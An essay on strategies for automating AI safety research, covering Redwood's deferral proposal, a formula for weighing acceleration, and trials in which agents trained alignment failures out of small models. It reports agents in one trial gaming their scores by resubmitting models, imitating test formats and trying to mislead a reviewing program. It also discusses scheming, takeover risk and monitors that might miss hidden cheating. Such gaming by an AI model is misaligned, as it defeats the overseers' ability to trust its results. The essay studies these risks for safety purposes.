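In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the aim in detail in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They think people may have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of making later systems safe. If so, they want people to hand that work to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme.

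Greenblatt and Stastny want to bring forward the date when AI systems can do all safety work, relative to the dates when systems reach more dangerous abilities. The systems would then have longer to work before the dangers arrive, and they would need less ability to reason in ways that people can't read. The two suggest training on tasks such as forecasting, which require good judgement but have outcomes that developers can score. Developers would then test which kinds of training carry over to conceptual research. Commercial pressure favours work with quick, measurable results, so companies may neglect the abilities that conceptual research needs.

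Greenblatt and Stastny want to avoid bringing the dangerous abilities forward but accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They would consider making AI systems more useful at everything only late in the process and if they had no better options, because it would clearly speed up AI progress. They also worry that any system good enough to take over safety research might already be extremely powerful. If it had to learn from limited evidence as efficiently as the best human experts, it could far surpass them by studying more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

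Wei Dai, who writes on LessWrong, proposes a different use for strategic competence. He hopes AI systems could become good enough at strategy to see that building ever more capable successors is too dangerous before anyone knows how to align them. They might then help people arrange a pause. He previously wanted to improve AI systems' philosophical ability, but now thinks that may be too hard. Like philosophy, strategy provides little feedback, but its goal is clearer, and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that are easier to train. His proposal assumes that AI systems near human level are aligned. If they aren't, better strategy could help them take over.

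One reader replied that many people already understand the danger but can't coordinate. Another expected strategic competence to improve with general ability anyway, and thought it would be harder to produce advice that rival parties would all have reason to trust. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that AI companies might ignore an AI system's advice to slow down. A company might even train its systems to stop mentioning the company's recklessness.

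### When the strategy would pay

The trade-off has a simple form. Suppose a project brings forward the date of automated safety research by *x* months and the date of the dangerous abilities by *y* months. The interval between the two dates grows by *x* − *y* months, but everyone whose work depends on the calendar loses *y* months. If *g* is the value of an extra month between the dates and *c* is the value of a month of ordinary preparation, the project's net value is

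*g*(*x* − *y*) − *cy*,

which is positive when

*x*/*y* > 1 + *c*/*g*.

If *g* equals *c*, the project must speed up automated safety research by more than twice as much as it speeds up the dangerous abilities. If *x* is six months and *y* is two, the project gains four months and loses two. If *y* is four instead, it gains two months and loses four. Someone who values a month close to powerful AI at two ordinary months, as Christiano did, would accept any ratio of *x* to *y* above 1.5.

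A LessWrong writer argued in 2026 that such projects are a bad bet. The writer expects *y* to be close to *x*, because AI systems struggle with both kinds of research for much the same reasons. They judge evidence poorly, handle messy conceptual problems badly and are unreliable when there is no known answer. Gains in a narrow skill also tend to spread to other skills. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models. The writer accepts that philosophical ability probably helps alignment more than it helps capability research, but doubts that anyone can improve it without improving other abilities too. The writer would change their mind if shown examples of narrow gains with no wider use.

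The writer also thinks *c* is large. Campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment method and developing technology to verify how others use computing power all take calendar time. Better AI systems would do little to replace that time for campaigning, because the companies with the most computing power and the best models would also have the advantage in lobbying.

Some defenders answer that companies already spend billions of dollars on capabilities, so safety researchers are unlikely to add anything. The writer replies that three claims are hard to believe all at once: that improving these abilities is very tractable, that they overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already found all the easy capability gains. If a small team can quickly make models better at conceptual reasoning, and conceptual reasoning helps with capability research, then the companies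 had missed an easy gain. Conjecture had argued earlier, in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, that obvious ideas can go unused for years.

Greenblatt and Stastny avoid the contradiction because they think companies neglect abilities that are slow to measure. But their position also means they can't assume the side effect is zero. The overlap is a matter of degree, and nobody has measured *x* or *y* for any such project.

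### Skill and trust

The LessWrong writer also objects that *x* may be zero. Handing over research requires systems that are good at it and that people have reason to trust, so the handover waits for whichever comes later. Suppose systems become skilled enough in month 12 and trustworthy enough in month 18, and the dangerous abilities arrive in month 24. A project that brings the skill forward to month 6 leaves the handover in month 18. If it also brings the dangerous abilities forward to month 22, the time available for automated safety research shrinks from six months to four.

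The writer expects skill to improve with general progress, while developers still can't reliably prevent even familiar problems such as flattery. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this concern. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. However, it also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its released models over time.

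Greenblatt and Stastny agree that people need both. Most of their essay assumes that someone has dealt with scheming separately, and they think scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time. Their disagreement with the writer is mainly about where extra effort does the most good. The writer prefers work such as making models less able to tell a test from real use, which helps establish trust and probably adds little to capability. The writer is confident that the other strategy takes unnecessary risk, but not that it is harmful overall. Researchers who pursue it should at least invite criticism in advance and plan how to handle a dangerous discovery.

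### What automated researchers have achieved

Trials in 2026 tested how much safety research AI systems could already do. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that repairs safety failures in language models with little human help. The agent reduced flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks, and did better than methods that don't adapt as they go. In another Anthropic project that spring, agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a small version of the problem of overseeing systems smarter than people. Anthropic said the agents outperformed human researchers.

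Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the most detailed trial in August. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, made-up claims and reward hacking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the problem out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

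Four other agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Each of the five researchers then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and showed the result to all five. They could keep trying for up to 48 hours. They knew which tests counted but never saw the questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

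For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no improvement on one test scores zero.

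The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents didn't know about, and the method chosen for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, the trained models did better in almost every case. The agents seem to need several tests to find methods that generalise, since the methods they developed against only one didn't.

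Chen and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the one Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind, where a model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because its only task was to raise the score on this audit.

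### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods. Each had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

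But only the agents could test and revise their ideas, and they could do so many times. Their figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, compared with about four human ideas, so luck alone gives them an advantage. If all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about five points on average. That is far too little to explain the result for deception.

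Revision of existing ideas better explains the agents' results. The best human idea for addressing deception and the agents' best method both involve training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question, using its own honest answers as examples. They differ mainly in their refinements. Agents that started from a human idea also did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, but both groups had read the same literature, much of it by human researchers.

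This suggests that the agents' advantage lies in running many experiments cheaply. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, and paid the human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents' ideas were less original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. When Chen and colleagues required the agents to use more novel methods, results improved on one failure and were mixed on another.

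The study does not test the abilities that Greenblatt and Stastny want to advance. Every failure in it already had tests that could score an attempt automatically, so the agents never had to judge conceptual work with no known answer. The study is better evidence that existing systems can speed up measurable safety research without deliberate efforts to improve their abilities.

### Side effects and cheating in the trial

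The repaired models seem to have become slightly less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up, but the instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check would miss most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But if the methods had no true effect and their results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. The methods share some models and test questions, so the real odds are less extreme, but a real loss is still a more likely explanation than chance.

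On these tests, the methods therefore look like Hendrycks and Mazeika's model B, or slightly worse. This eases the concern that they would speed up AI capabilities, but companies may not adopt a method that makes models worse at following instructions.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts in the trial (2.4%) as cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others had imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the monitor that confirmed these cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it might miss cheating that the agents are good at hiding. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that others might.

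Handing over research on a large scale would involve many agents working together, which may add risks. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### No comparison on equal terms

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether models that now help to build their successors can give alignment researchers "the same kind of uplift". The published trials don't answer this, because none of them has compared the same agents' progress on a safety problem and a capability problem, with the same time and computing power for each.

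Companies' own measures of how much AI contributes to their research don't separate safety research from capability research. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed is about capability scores. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them 12 times as productive, but they don't give separate figures for the two kinds of research. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at particular jobs, such as monitoring training runs, but both kinds of research need those jobs done.

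A separate figure for safety research could still be misleading if it gave only AI's share of the work. One EA Forum writer imagines that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people could do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that can proceed at the same time, but each takes 25 years of sequential work. If AI did all of the 900 person-years, its share would be 90%, but the job would still take 25 years. If AI did none of the 900 but made the four lines of thought ten times as fast, they would take two and a half years, and the job would take five years because of the five-year pieces.

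Another EA Forum writer tried to forecast, without running a trial, which kind of research AI will speed up tenfold first. The writer rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research on seven factors from 1 to 10, where a higher number means AI can speed up the area more easily. The ratings combine the writer's judgements with those of three AI models. The table shows the average ratings for each group.

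| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is easy to verify | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, not computing power, is the main limit | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Work is routine and needs little new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Scheming AI systems are unlikely to sabotage it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
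| Plenty of data is available | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The writer concluded that AI will probably speed up most capability research first. This result depends heavily on the weight given to each factor, which the writer chose after about a week's thought. If computing power counted a little more than twice as much, safety research would come out ahead, because extra AI researchers don't help much when chips are the bottleneck.

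One commenter thought that capability research would also become harder to verify. Once AI systems can do week-long tasks, checking whether a new version is better at them takes much longer, while many safety questions still have quick tests. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will instead become the slower of the two to test. The failures they studied show up within minutes, but more dangerous ones may appear only when agents work for days. In 48 hours, five agents can complete at most 480 half-hour training runs, but only five two-day tests. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

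The forecast suggests ways to favour safety research without making AI systems more capable in general. Researchers can make more safety problems measurable, as Chen and colleagues did, or write detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out. Companies can also use each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities, which is the idea behind Anthropic's 14-day wait. In the formula, these steps increase *x* while adding less to *y* than training a model to reason better would. However, the forecaster warns that tools for automating safety research could spill over into capability research.

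A fair trial could give two groups of the same agents 48 hours each, one to reduce deception and the other to raise a model's mathematics score. Judging whether they made equal progress would be harder, because Chen and colleagues chose, for each failure, a model with plenty of room to improve, whereas companies have already spent years raising mathematics scores. If the safety group closed more of its gap, that might be because fewer people had worked on its problem, and that advantage would shrink as the agents used up the easy gains.
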